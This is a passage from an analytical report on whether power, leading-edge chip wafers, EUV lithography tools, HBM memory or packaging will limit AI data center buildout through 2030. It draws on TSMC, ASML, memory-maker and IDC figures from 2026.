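On the other side, Musk said at Davos in January 2026 that by later that year the world might be producing more chips than it could turn on. He made an exception for China, whose growth in electricity he called "tremendous", Fortune reported. In a February interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, he argued that chip output was growing almost exponentially while electricity output outside China was nearly flat, and asked how the chips would be turned on.

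Musk proposed putting the data centers in orbit and running them on sunlight. Ma (2026) reports Musk's prediction that AI would be mainly a space-based business by the start of the next decade, because it would be much cheaper to run there. Musk's company SpaceX would launch the hardware, so it would benefit greatly from an electricity shortage on the ground.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that flat electricity output is a policy choice that a country can change, and that economics also contributes to it. American utilities built little for years because demand barely grew. Musk also compares growth rates but not levels, and AI's share of American electricity is still small enough to keep rising for several years.

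The prediction had not come true by late 2026. If chips were piling up across the industry, buyers would have started to delay deliveries. Instead, Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*, report that second-quarter server revenue rose 52% from a year earlier, with GPU servers accounting for $87.4 billion. Higher prices explain part of that increase, but buyers do not usually pay record prices for machines they expect to store. TSMC, which would have been among the first to hear about a pile-up, was reporting the opposite.

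Musk's plans also suggest that he expects chips to be scarce. By October he was in talks with TSMC about Terafab, a huge chip factory complex he plans to build in Texas. This is consistent with his view of electricity if he believes that power will be plentiful in orbit, where chips would then be the limit. But on Earth in 2026, he and other customers could not get enough chips.

### The forecasts that power comes next

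In September 2026 TrendForce concluded that power and the grid would be AI's next bottleneck. According to IT之家's *集邦咨询：AI基建瓶颈正从“缺芯”转向“缺电”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, TrendForce puts worldwide demand for data center capacity at about 161 GW in 2026 and 490.7 GW in 2030. It expects that grids will be able to deliver only 222.6 GW to data centers by 2030, leaving a gap of 268 GW. TrendForce's *AI Server Boom Outpaces U.S. Grid Buildout* places the widest gap in the United States, with delays concentrated in the PJM, ERCOT (Texas) and MISO (much of the Midwest) grid regions.

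Those figures imply that demand grows by about 32% a year. At a steady rate, it would reach 213 GW in 2027 and 281 GW in 2028, passing TrendForce's 2030 figure for the grid about two years early. This is consistent with the firm's statement that the gap widens after 2028. TrendForce's forecast is about the end of the decade, so it does not contradict TSMC's report that chips were scarce in 2026 and would be scarcer in 2027.

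The size of the gap is uncertain, even though it is given to three digits. TrendForce derives demand from server shipments, so it assumes that chipmakers can deliver and that customers keep buying. But customers would not keep buying servers for years without the power to run them. At the ratio in Van Nieuwerburgh's 200 MW example, 268 GW of AI servers would cost about $7.5 trillion. Buyers would cancel orders or pay for other sources of power long before idle stock reached that size. The comparison is also with what the grid can deliver, which appears to leave out generators at data centers.

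Forecasts of demand differ by almost as much as the shortfall TrendForce predicts. Gartner (2026) also warns that grid supply will be insufficient by 2030, and expects data centers to use a little over 1,200 TWh that year. If they use about half their capacity on average, as Gartner's 2026 figures imply, that is roughly 280 GW of capacity, or 210 GW less than TrendForce expects. Combined with TrendForce's estimate of grid supply, Gartner's demand forecast would leave a shortfall of less than 60 GW.

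Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, also said at a chip industry fair in Taiwan in September that the main limit on expansion had now moved from chips to power, according to IT之家. This seems to conflict with Dylan Patel's account in March that Google was short of chips, not data centers. Google's situation may have changed in those six months. Vahdat was also presenting systems of up to a million processors, and finding enough power for one such system can be difficult even when a company has spare capacity spread over many smaller sites.

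### How Epoch's 2024 estimate has fared

Before most of these statements, Epoch AI tried to compare the two limits directly. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, estimated the largest training run that each input would allow by 2030. (A training run is the long calculation that produces an AI model, and its size is the total number of operations.)

| Limit in 2030 | Quantity available | Largest training run, in operations |
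|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |

The ranges overlap heavily, but power was the tighter limit at both ends. Epoch concluded overall that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's in 2022.

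Epoch's estimate for a single campus now looks cautious. The largest sites reached about 1 GW in late 2026, the bottom of Epoch's range, with four years left in the forecast. If the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 5 GW around the end of 2028. Companies found power faster than Epoch had thought likely, largely by building their own generation. By December 2025, Epoch was arguing that power would probably not stop the American buildout.

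Chip output is also on course to meet Epoch's central estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run. Epoch has since counted about 20 million sold to all customers by the end of 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027 and approach two billion by the end of 2030. A single developer would need only about a twentieth of that total for that run, but it is doubtful that fabs can sustain such growth for four more years.

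Epoch's ranking of the two limits has done worse so far, since chips appear to have been scarcer than power in 2026. This is only weak evidence against the ranking, which was for 2030 and for a single enormous calculation that may need most of its power in one place. Total AI computing, by contrast, can spread across hundreds of sites, wherever a power connection is available.

### Money and demand in autumn 2026

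All of these arguments assume that customers want more computing and can pay for it. In October 2026 investors were less sure. Asian chip stocks, including Samsung, SK Hynix and the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, fell sharply. Park attributes the fall to talk of slowing down AI development, investors' doubts that AI companies could earn enough to justify their spending, and higher interest rates that threatened to make borrowing more expensive.

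If money rather than power were the binding limit, customers would cancel or postpone orders for both chips and turbines, and rents for computing would fall. TSMC's figures showed none of this. The company expected sales of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion in the fourth quarter, about 6% more than analysts had forecast, according to Zhang. Analysts expected it, on average, to spend about $75 billion on new capacity in 2027, and Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, an English summary of the call, also reports no sign of slower demand for AI processors.

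But those figures show trouble late. Customers commit to TSMC years ahead, so a company that loses access to credit in October may still be receiving chips the following summer. Wei had examined the cloud companies' finances in January and found them "very rich". That is true of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which can pay for much of their spending out of profits. His finding is less reassuring about the AI developers that rent from them, which depend on new funding or very fast sales growth to pay their bills.

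Suppliers find demand just as hard to judge. Wei said in January that cloud companies had shown him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and that TSMC's own use of it had raised productivity in its fabs by 1 or 2%. When asked whether the industry could have three to five good years in a row, he answered, "I do not know." TSMC has nevertheless decided to build another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, which will not start volume production until the first half of 2028.

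## How much AI computing can leading-edge fabs supply?

By 2030, leading-edge fabs could probably make enough AI chips to add 110 to 200 GW of capacity a year, up from about 30 GW in 2026. Until about 2028, the main limit is factory space, especially at TSMC, whose new fabs will not be ready before then. After that, the main limit may be the supply of EUV tools. In March 2026, Patel estimated that ASML's output would limit AI chip production to about 200 GW a year at the end of the decade.

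### Printing a wafer

A fab builds a chip on a wafer in dozens of patterned layers, one at a time. For each layer, machines lay down a thin film and coat it with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A lithography tool projects a pattern onto the photoresist from a mask, which works like a stencil. Chemicals then wash away part of the photoresist and eat into the film underneath. After cleaning, the wafer goes back for its next layer. Patel says a wafer on TSMC's 3-nanometer process, N3, needs about 70 masks, about 20 of them for layers that require EUV light.

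EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 for the most advanced deep-ultraviolet (DUV) tools, which print the coarser layers. The shorter wavelength allows finer lines, but the light is very hard to produce and control. A laser hits each droplet of tin three times, and the last pulse makes the tin give off EUV light. Glass would absorb that light, so about 18 mirrors, mostly from the German company Carl Zeiss, steer it. The mask and the wafer accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the force of gravity while the tool prints an area of 26 by 33 millimeters, then moves to the next. Successive layers must line up to within about 3 nanometers.

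ASML needs many months to assemble each tool in the Netherlands, take it apart, fly it to the customer on several planes, and rebuild and retest it there.

### From EUV tools to gigawatts

Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin systems, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, requires about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers on an older 5-nanometer process and 170,000 memory wafers. At 20 EUV passes each, the N3 wafers alone need 1.1 million passes. Patel puts the total for all the wafers at about 2 million. Most of the other 900,000 must be for memory, because the 5-nanometer wafers would need only 120,000 even at 20 passes each. That leaves between four and five passes per memory wafer.

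A tool that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year. Two million passes therefore take 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds up to 3.5.

He then adds up the tools. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 at the start of 2026, and he expected ASML to ship about 70 that year and 80 in 2027, rising to about 100 in 2030. The total is roughly 700 tools. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, they could make 200 GW of AI chips a year. Altman has talked of adding a gigawatt a week in 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

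The 200 GW figure counts tools that ASML ships during 2030 as if they had run all year. Excluding them leaves about 580 to 630 tools, enough for 165 to 180 GW.

By the same ratio, EUV tools were not the limit on AI chips in 2026. The 250 to 300 already installed could have made enough chips for 71 to 86 GW, more than twice the 30 GW that Patel expected data centers to add. The rest of their capacity went to phones, PCs and other products. The comparison is rough because many of that year's AI chips were Blackwells, which use an older process with a different number of EUV layers.

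### How far the ceiling moves

The estimate reduces to one formula:

AI chips (GW per year) = tools × passes per tool per year × AI's share of passes ÷ passes per gigawatt

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Ceiling in 2030 (GW per year) |
|---|---|
| None (Patel's figures without his rounding) | 207 |
| AI gets 60% of EUV capacity instead of all of it | 124 |
| Tools expose 100 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 276 |
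| Each N3 wafer needs 25 EUV passes instead of 20 | 182 |
| Each wafer yields a fifth fewer good chips | 166 |
| There are 800 tools instead of 700 | 237 |

AI's share of EUV capacity makes the biggest difference. Patel says it will not reach 100%, but his forecasts imply that it is rising quickly. The 30 GW he expected for 2026 would take 35 to 42% of the EUV capacity installed at the start of that year, and the 70 GW he forecast for 2028 would take 54 to 61% of the capacity he expected by then.

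Faster tools could offset much of this. ASML is working to raise the power of its light source from about 500 watts to 1,000, which would let each tool expose more wafers per hour. Patel left these improvements out for simplicity. But hundreds of the tools in use in 2030 will be older ones that owners can only partly upgrade.

The number of EUV layers is harder to predict because AI chips will move from N3 to 2-nanometer and later processes. TSMC said in January that capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more on N2, its 2-nanometer process, than on N3, and will cost more again on the next process. This is partly because manufacturing is getting more complicated, so the number of EUV passes per wafer may well rise.

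A ceiling in gigawatts is also only an approximate ceiling on computing. Patel's ratio implies about 18 kilowatts of server power per N3 wafer. If Nvidia designed chips that drew a quarter more power for the same amount of silicon, the ceiling in gigawatts would rise by a quarter, but the amount of computing might rise by less.

### How many tools will ASML build?

Patel gives ASML's current output as 70 EUV tools a year in one place and 60 in another. ASML's sales are compatible with either figure. At his prices of $300 million to $400 million per tool, 70 tools would bring in $21 billion to $28 billion. That is about half of the €43 billion to €45 billion in total sales that ASML (2026) forecast in July for the year. It is plausible that the rest comes from service and the hundreds of DUV tools that ASML also sells each year.

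Patel's forecast of ASML's growth now looks too low. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. If EUV production grows at the same rate, it would rise from 70 tools a year to 91 in 2027 and 118 in 2028. Even with no growth after 2028, chipmakers would have 765 to 815 tools by the end of 2030, enough for about 220 to 230 GW. If production starts from 60 tools a year instead, they would have 690 to 740, close to Patel's original total.

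If AI gets 50% to 86% of that larger stock, fabs would supply roughly 110 to 200 GW of AI computing a year. The upper figure of 86% is the share of N3 that SemiAnalysis expects AI to take in 2027. Faster tools would raise the range.

ASML may also expand further. In October, it said that its planned capacity would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028 and that it was looking for ways to add more (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). It has the money to do so, with quarterly net income of almost €5 billion (Nordqvist, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, 2026).

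TSMC was less worried about tools. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in July that the company plans with its toolmakers well in advance and did not foresee any bottlenecks to its expansion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He and ASML could both be right, because TSMC may have reserved the tools it needs, which would leave other chipmakers to feel the shortage first.

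### The squeeze on N3

TSMC's immediate problem in 2026 was a lack of cleanrooms, the halls where chips are made in filtered air because a speck of dust can ruin them. More EUV tools would not have helped until the company finished new buildings. In the meantime it was moving some N3 steps to other fabs, and Chiam and colleagues expected the N3 lines to run above nominal capacity in the second half of the year.

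The shortage developed quickly because several product lines reached N3 at the same time. Until 2026, the process mostly made phone and PC chips for companies such as Apple and Qualcomm. Then Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 moved to it, and Google sharply increased production of its N3 chip, the TPU v7. The ordinary processors and network switches in Rubin racks also use N3. Chiam and colleagues include them in AI's share of N3 output, which is just under 60% in 2026 and a modeled 86% in 2027.

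Their figures also allow a rough estimate of wafer volume. Phones alone were due to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and all non-AI uses together made up a little over 40% of output, so total output must have been more than a million wafers, with over 600,000 for AI. At Patel's ratio, that is enough for at least 11 GW of Rubin systems. Much of the rest of that year's new capacity came from Blackwell chips, which Nvidia was still shipping in larger numbers than Rubin.

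### What TSMC is building

TSMC has roughly doubled its capital spending in two years. It spent $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025, and in July 2026 it raised that year's budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. It planned to spend 70 to 80% of that on advanced processes. TSMC also announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which by an analyst's count brought its total commitments there to $265 billion. Wei said the new money would pay for at least four more fabs but gave no schedule, because the pace depends on the market. In Taiwan, TSMC is building 13 fabs for leading-edge chips and packaging over several years.

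Wei said in January that the year's spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029. The first of the new N3 fabs, in Tainan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027, according to techsoda. Zhang reports that one in Arizona will follow in the third quarter of that year. TSMC expects to open another in Tainan and one in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2028.

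TSMC's forecast is fairly close to Patel's ceiling. In January it expected revenue from AI processors to grow at a mid-to-high-50s percent annual rate from 2024 to 2029. Going from 30 GW of new AI capacity in 2026 to 200 GW in 2030 would require growth of about 61% a year. Some of TSMC's revenue growth comes from higher wafer prices, so the January forecast implies fewer chips than Patel's ceiling would allow. By July Wei said growth would be stronger than the January forecast, but he declined to give a new number.

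TSMC's capital spending has risen only slightly faster than its sales. Its October forecast implies 2026 sales of about $176 billion (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The capital budget is 34 to 36% of that, compared with about a third in 2025.

### Older processes

If EUV tools are scarce, chipmakers could make AI processors without them. Patel's interviewer suggested 7-nanometer chips, which fabs can print with DUV tools by exposing the finest layers several times. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is a 7-nanometer chip, and a Blackwell chip is only about three times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. Part of that gain comes from better design rather than smaller transistors. The interviewer guessed that 7-nanometer fabs could supply another 50 or 100 GW.

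Patel replied that arithmetic speed understates the difference. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves much more slowly between chips than inside them. It moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighboring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. An older process fits less computing on each chip, so more of the data has to cross the slow links. As evidence, Patel compared Blackwell with Hopper, the generation before it. Blackwell's arithmetic is two or three times faster, but when the two serve certain large Chinese models at 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, Blackwell does about 20 times as much work.

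This example partly supports the other side. Patel says Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of process, so the 20-fold gain came from design and networking. He agrees that Nvidia could build some of those improvements into a new 7-nanometer chip, and he does not rule out a return to 7 nanometers if computing becomes valuable enough.

Making AI chips on older lines has two other problems that seem more serious. Those chips use more electricity for the same work, so making them makes sense only where power is easier to get than newer chips. TSMC also already uses its older lines to relieve the shortage, by converting 5-nanometer tools to N3 and running some production steps across its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer fabs. Making AI chips on those lines would leave less capacity to support N3 production.

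### Wafers from phones

Switching wafers from phone chips to AI chips is faster than building new fabs, since the existing fabs are already running. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for phones in 2026 could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. That is 109,000 wafers, or about 2 GW at Patel's ratio. Switching all the N3 phone wafers would add about 8 GW.

Some wafers will probably shift from phone chips to AI chips without any decision by TSMC, because expensive memory is raising phone prices and reducing demand for phones. But each wafer can be reallocated only once, so if AI takes 86% of N3 capacity in 2027, little will be left to shift. N2 capacity used for phone chips could become the next source. The extra AI processors would also need memory and packaging.

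### Intel, Samsung and Terafab

Customers who can't get enough wafers from TSMC can try Samsung or Intel. Samsung has won orders for two generations of Tesla chips, which Tesla is also developing with TSMC, and has entered Nvidia's data center supply chain. Intel has US government backing. Chiam and colleagues think the shortage may push more customers toward both companies, even though TSMC is clearly ahead technically.

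Wei, who has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from changing chipmakers, says the switch would be slow. By his account, a customer needs two or three years to learn a new process, make test chips and adapt its design, and increasing production takes another one or two.

Intel and Samsung could relieve the shortage before 2030 if they have cleanroom space ready sooner than TSMC. They would do less to increase the maximum supply after that, because they also buy their EUV tools from ASML. Chinese companies are developing their own EUV tools, but Patel doubts they will be producing them in large numbers by 2030.

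Musk's Terafab project also depends on ASML. Focus Taiwan describes it as a plan to make chips for Tesla's cars and humanoid robots and for SpaceX's spacecraft. According to Patel, Musk wants to produce a million wafers a month, which no company has yet done on a single process. If those were all N3-class logic wafers with 20 EUV passes each, they would require about 400 EUV tools, or nearly six years of ASML's output at the 2026 rate.

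Musk would also need people who know how to run a leading-edge fab. Wei responded publicly to the project by saying that there are no shortcuts. In its talks with Musk, TSMC was considering using some of Terafab's capacity, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared fab. On those terms, Terafab would be more like another TSMC site that Musk helped pay for than a new competitor.

### Why suppliers hold back

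The 2026 shortage began with cautious decisions three years earlier. Judging from its spending totals, TSMC invested $66 billion in 2021 and 2022 combined, during the pandemic boom in electronics. It then spent only about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, as the AI boom was starting. A fab takes two or three years to build, so TSMC would have had to start more of them in those years to have enough in 2026.

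A chipmaker that builds too many fabs has to keep paying for the idle ones, but it can still make high profits from full fabs if it builds too few. TSMC's gross margin reached 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Building too few risks losing customers, though for now most of them have no other supplier. Patel adds that TSMC prefers to give wafers to makers of ordinary processors rather than use them for some AI chips, because it expects the processor makers' business to be steadier.

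TSMC also discounts its customers' forecasts. Wei said in July that he believed each one was honest, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth." Companies competing for the same users can each expect growth that only one of them will achieve.

These discounts compound along the supply chain. Patel thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic know how much computing they need, that Nvidia plans for somewhat less, and that some companies further back plan for only half. If four suppliers in a row each built 10% less than their customer asked for, the last would fall short by about a third. ASML is near the far end of this chain and, by Patel's account, has more than 10,000 suppliers of its own. One of them, Zeiss, probably has fewer than a thousand people working on EUV optics and can't quickly train more.

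Firm orders could persuade these companies to expand by moving the risk to the buyer. Shilov (2026) reports in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that in October customers were eager to reserve ASML's machines as far ahead as 2030. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Wei said the same month that he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC was building.

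## Do memory and packaging bind before logic chips do?

Packaging limited AI chip production the most in 2023 and 2024. In early 2026 the main limit was probably the supply of N3 wafers, and by the end of that year memory was about as scarce. Memory will probably be scarcer than N3 wafers in 2027 and for part of 2028, because most new memory fabs will open later than TSMC's next N3 fabs.

### Why a processor needs fast memory

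A language model produces each token by multiplying its input by billions of stored numbers, called weights. The weights don't fit on the processor, so they are kept in memory chips beside it, and the processor reads them again for every token. It also reads the KV cache, a record of the text so far that grows as the text gets longer. One pass through the weights can serve many users, but each user has a separate KV cache. If the data arrive too slowly, the processor's arithmetic units sit idle.

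HBM is made of DRAM, the kind of memory used in phones, PCs and servers, but has far more connections to the processor. Patel compares how much data HBM and ordinary DDR5 memory can each move across the same stretch of a processor's edge, about 11 to 13 millimeters. HBM4, the generation that Nvidia's Rubin uses, fits 2,048 data lines into that space, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, for a total of roughly 2.5 terabytes a second. DDR5 fits 64 or 128 lines and moves 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, so HBM4 is 20 to 40 times as fast.

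Suppose a model has 100 gigabytes of weights and its processor has room along its edges for eight stacks of HBM. With HBM4, the processor could read all the weights about 200 times a second. With DDR5 along the same edges, it could read them only 5 to 10 times a second. Designers can't simply add more edge, because lithography tools limit the size of a single chip, and the chip needs some of its edges for links to other chips.

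Patel's interviewer asked whether AI agents that work unattended for hours could use ordinary DRAM, since a wafer of it holds three to four times as many bits. Patel answered that most of the processor's arithmetic capacity would go unused, and that customers don't want slow models. He thinks Anthropic could already cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model by a factor of four or five by running it at about half speed. The technical objection is stronger, because customers might accept slower answers if computing became expensive enough, but a processor built to receive 20 terabytes of data a second could still do little with one terabyte a second.

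### Why HBM uses so much silicon

To make HBM, a manufacturer thins the DRAM chips, runs metal-filled channels vertically through them and stacks 8 or 12 of them on a base chip that communicates with the processor. The channels and extra circuits take up space that could otherwise store data. A single bad layer or joint can ruin the whole stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of surviving the process, only about 89% of 12-layer stacks would work.

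Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. They expected the ratio to approach four as the industry moved to HBM4 in 2026, and to rise further with its successor, HBM4E. Higher speeds also make good stacks harder to produce. Nvidia wanted about 11 billion bits a second from each line of HBM4, and Micron in particular was struggling to reach that speed.

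Their figures imply that HBM made up only about 9% of the DRAM bits that customers wanted in 2026. If HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, it would have needed 22 to 28% of the wafer area.

### How phones and PCs ran short

Memory makers lost money in 2023, and Patel says they had built no new fabs for three or four years. They therefore increased HBM output largely by using capacity that would otherwise have made other memory. In October 2025, SK Hynix told investors that chipmakers' focus on HBM was constraining the supply of general-purpose memory. It had already sold nearly all its 2026 output of both kinds of memory, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025).

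By March 2026, Patel put the price of ordinary DRAM at about $12 a gigabyte, up from $3 or $4. The increase adds about $100 to the cost of parts for an iPhone with 12 gigabytes. It hurts makers of cheap phones more, because memory is a larger share of their costs and their margins are thinner.

The price rise also reversed the incentive that had favored HBM. Memory makers used to earn more on HBM than on ordinary DRAM, but they had agreed HBM's 2026 prices in advance. By March, margins on ordinary DRAM were close to or above those on HBM. Chiam and colleagues concluded that AI companies would have to pay more to get extra HBM. By autumn, Micron had an 88% margin on consumer memory, even though that was its only business to ship less than in the previous quarter (Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*).

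AI companies agreed to pay more for HBM. Micron said on its September earnings call that its 2027 HBM prices were up sharply, which had narrowed the margin gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM (Bao, 2026, *美光电话会*). SK Hynix also expected the gap to narrow. But a narrower gap may still leave ordinary DRAM more profitable in 2027, which would give memory makers little reason to shift more wafers to HBM than they have promised.

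In December 2026 the research firm IDC forecast that sales of consumer devices would fall for two years. The table combines IDC's figures, as Gangwar (2026) reports them in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, with earlier values calculated from IDC's growth rates.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped (millions) | 1,270 | 1,090 | 953 |
| Average phone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
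| PCs shipped (millions) | 296 | 255 | 227 |

IDC expects PC prices to rise another 15.7% in 2027 and shipments of phones priced under $200 to fall to about 180 million, from 533 million in 2025. The loss of cheap models raises the average phone price even where individual prices don't change, as 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) points out. But IDC also expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10 to 30%.

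These forecasts have changed a lot. In February, IDC (2026) expected phone shipments to fall 12.9% that year and then grow 1.9% in 2027. In August, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) raised the expected 2026 decline to 16.7% in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*. The December forecast is for a 14% decline in 2026 and a further 12.6% decline in 2027. Patel was far more pessimistic in March, when he thought shipments might drop to 800 million in 2026.

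### What memory makers expect for 2027 and 2028

IDC estimates that long-term supply agreements and firm AI orders take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and NAND, the flash memory that stores files. It expects no relief until the second half of 2028.

The three large memory makers also expect 2027 and 2028 to be tight:

- SK Hynix has long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for both years and expects the shortage to last through 2030, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Dong (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (an account of its October earnings call), adds that customers want more than twice as much as it can supply.
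- Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027 and expects supply to stay tight in 2028. It says that larger chips and more wiring steps will limit output of HBM4E and its successor, according to Kwon (2026) in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판"* ("Samsung: next year's HBM sold out").
- Micron has commitments for more than 75% of its 2027 output. It expects its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years to be much tighter than 2026, and can't say when supply will catch up.

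All three benefit when customers fear a shortage. SK Hynix also said that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, but that included deals it was still negotiating. A customer can ask all three companies for the same memory, so requests for twice the supply don't prove that demand is twice the supply. Micron's contracts are better evidence because customers must pay for their memory whether or not they take it, and have made $32 billion in financial commitments, mostly cash deposits.

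Patel expected no significant new fabs before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron bought a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older kinds of chips, and SK Hynix planned to have its new M15X fab at full capacity by the end of 2026. SK Hynix is also building the shells of later fabs ahead of schedule. But Kwon and Park (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판"* ("SK Hynix: DRAM and HBM sold out through 2029") that the company will open these fabs' cleanrooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. This limits its losses if demand falls but slows its response if demand keeps rising.

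### How much memory would fewer phones free up?

Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% cut in shipments of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free about 28 billion gigabits of DRAM, equal to about 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026 and nearly 80% of HBM demand. But each bit of HBM takes the wafer area of three or four ordinary bits, so the same wafers would make only a quarter to a third as many bits of HBM.

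| Cut in consumer devices | Share of DRAM demand freed | Freed bits as a share of HBM demand | HBM the same wafers could make, as a share of HBM demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 32% | 8 to 11% |
| 25% | 7% | 80% | 20 to 27% |
| 50% | 14% | 160% | 40 to 53% |

If HBM demand in 2026 matches the 30 GW of AI capacity that Patel expected that year, a 25% cut in consumer devices would free enough wafers to supply HBM for another 6 to 8 GW. A quarter of the N3 wafers meant for phones would make processors for only about 2 GW. The decline in consumer devices therefore does more to relieve the shortage of HBM than it does for the shortage of processors, at least in theory.

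In practice, the gain in HBM would be smaller. Phone makers cut cheap phones first, and those contain less memory than expensive ones. Memory makers also need stacking and testing equipment to turn extra wafers into HBM. Chiam and colleagues think memory makers had probably already planned for consumer shipments to fall 10 to 15%, so the declines IDC now forecasts for 2026 may free little capacity beyond what AI companies were already counting on.

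AI servers also compete for the ordinary DRAM that phones no longer use. The main processor in a Rubin system has 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor. A rack with 36 of these processors holds about 55 terabytes, as much as 4,600 iPhones.

### Joining processor and memory

A processor needs thousands of wires to each HBM stack, more than an ordinary circuit board can fit. In CoWoS, TSMC's main advanced packaging method, the processor and the stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin base with very fine wiring. The interposer sits on a larger base that connects the package to the server.

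Before the AI boom, few products needed this kind of packaging, so TSMC had little capacity for it. Nearly every large AI processor needed it, so when demand jumped in 2023, TSMC could make the chips faster than it could package them.

Packaging was easier to expand than chipmaking. The wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the circuits on a processor, so TSMC can print it with older and cheaper tools. Other companies can also do some of the work, and TSMC's customers have used the packaging contractors ASE and Amkor. Nvidia went to Amkor to package H200 chips for China. Intel offers an alternative called EMIB, which connects chips through small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. Amazon and Google were adopting it to different degrees for their own AI chips.

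In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as tight but easing. But in July, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that both CoWoS and leading-edge capacity were still tight and that demand was spilling over to other companies.

The two accounts are compatible because TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of N3 wafers it can make. CoWoS can therefore be fully booked without being the binding limit, since extra packaging lines would have no additional wafers to package. Packaging could become the bottleneck again if TSMC's wafer output grew faster than expected, but the outside contractors and Intel make a shortage like the one in 2023 less likely.

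### Memory or wafers in 2027?

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues expected memory to be the next constraint after N3 wafers, because any extra processors would quickly need more HBM.

By October, some large customers were asking for HBM stacks with 8 layers instead of 12. SK Hynix said the customers wanted to build more AI processors from a limited supply of memory. The same number of DRAM chips makes 50% more stacks this way. Each stack stores less, but it can keep all 2,048 data lines and so most of its speed. Dong cites press reports that the customer was Nvidia, and that it had also lowered its speed requirement for HBM4.

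This is the best evidence that memory had become the tighter limit for at least one major buyer. If processors had been scarcer, the buyer would have wanted as much memory as possible on each one. SK Hynix had a reason to present the change as a sign of strong demand, since investors feared the change would hurt sales. But the buyer's choice is still evidence of a memory shortage, because a processor with less memory is less useful. The compromise may be smaller in the next generation. If each HBM4E layer held a third more data, an 8-layer stack would store only 11% less than a 12-layer HBM4 stack.

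However, logic has fewer wafers left to divert from other products than memory does. AI is expected to use 86% of TSMC's N3 output in 2027, while large amounts of DRAM still go to phones and PCs. If AI companies add 50 GW in 2027, as Patel forecast, and HBM per gigawatt stays the same, they will need about two-thirds more HBM than in 2026. SK Hynix expects industry-wide DRAM sales to grow by around 25% in 2027. If DRAM wafer capacity, adjusted for denser chips, grows at the same rate, HBM would take 30 to 37% of it. Memory makers could allocate that much, but they would have to give up some of the most profitable sales they have ever made.

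Memory is therefore likely to limit AI chip production slightly more than N3 wafers do in 2027, but if only memory supply grew, customers would soon run short of processors. TSMC should have new N3 fabs in Tainan and Arizona running by the third quarter of that year, while most new memory fabs will start later.

Once enough fabs are open, makers of memory and processors will compete for EUV tools. By Patel's figures, memory accounts for roughly 40% of the EUV passes needed for a gigawatt of Rubin systems. Memory makers hope to reduce that share with 3D DRAM, which would build storage cells in vertical layers and get many more bits from each pass. Patel expects it around the end of the decade or early in the next, after memory makers complete a major refit of their fabs.

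## How much electricity can reach data centers?

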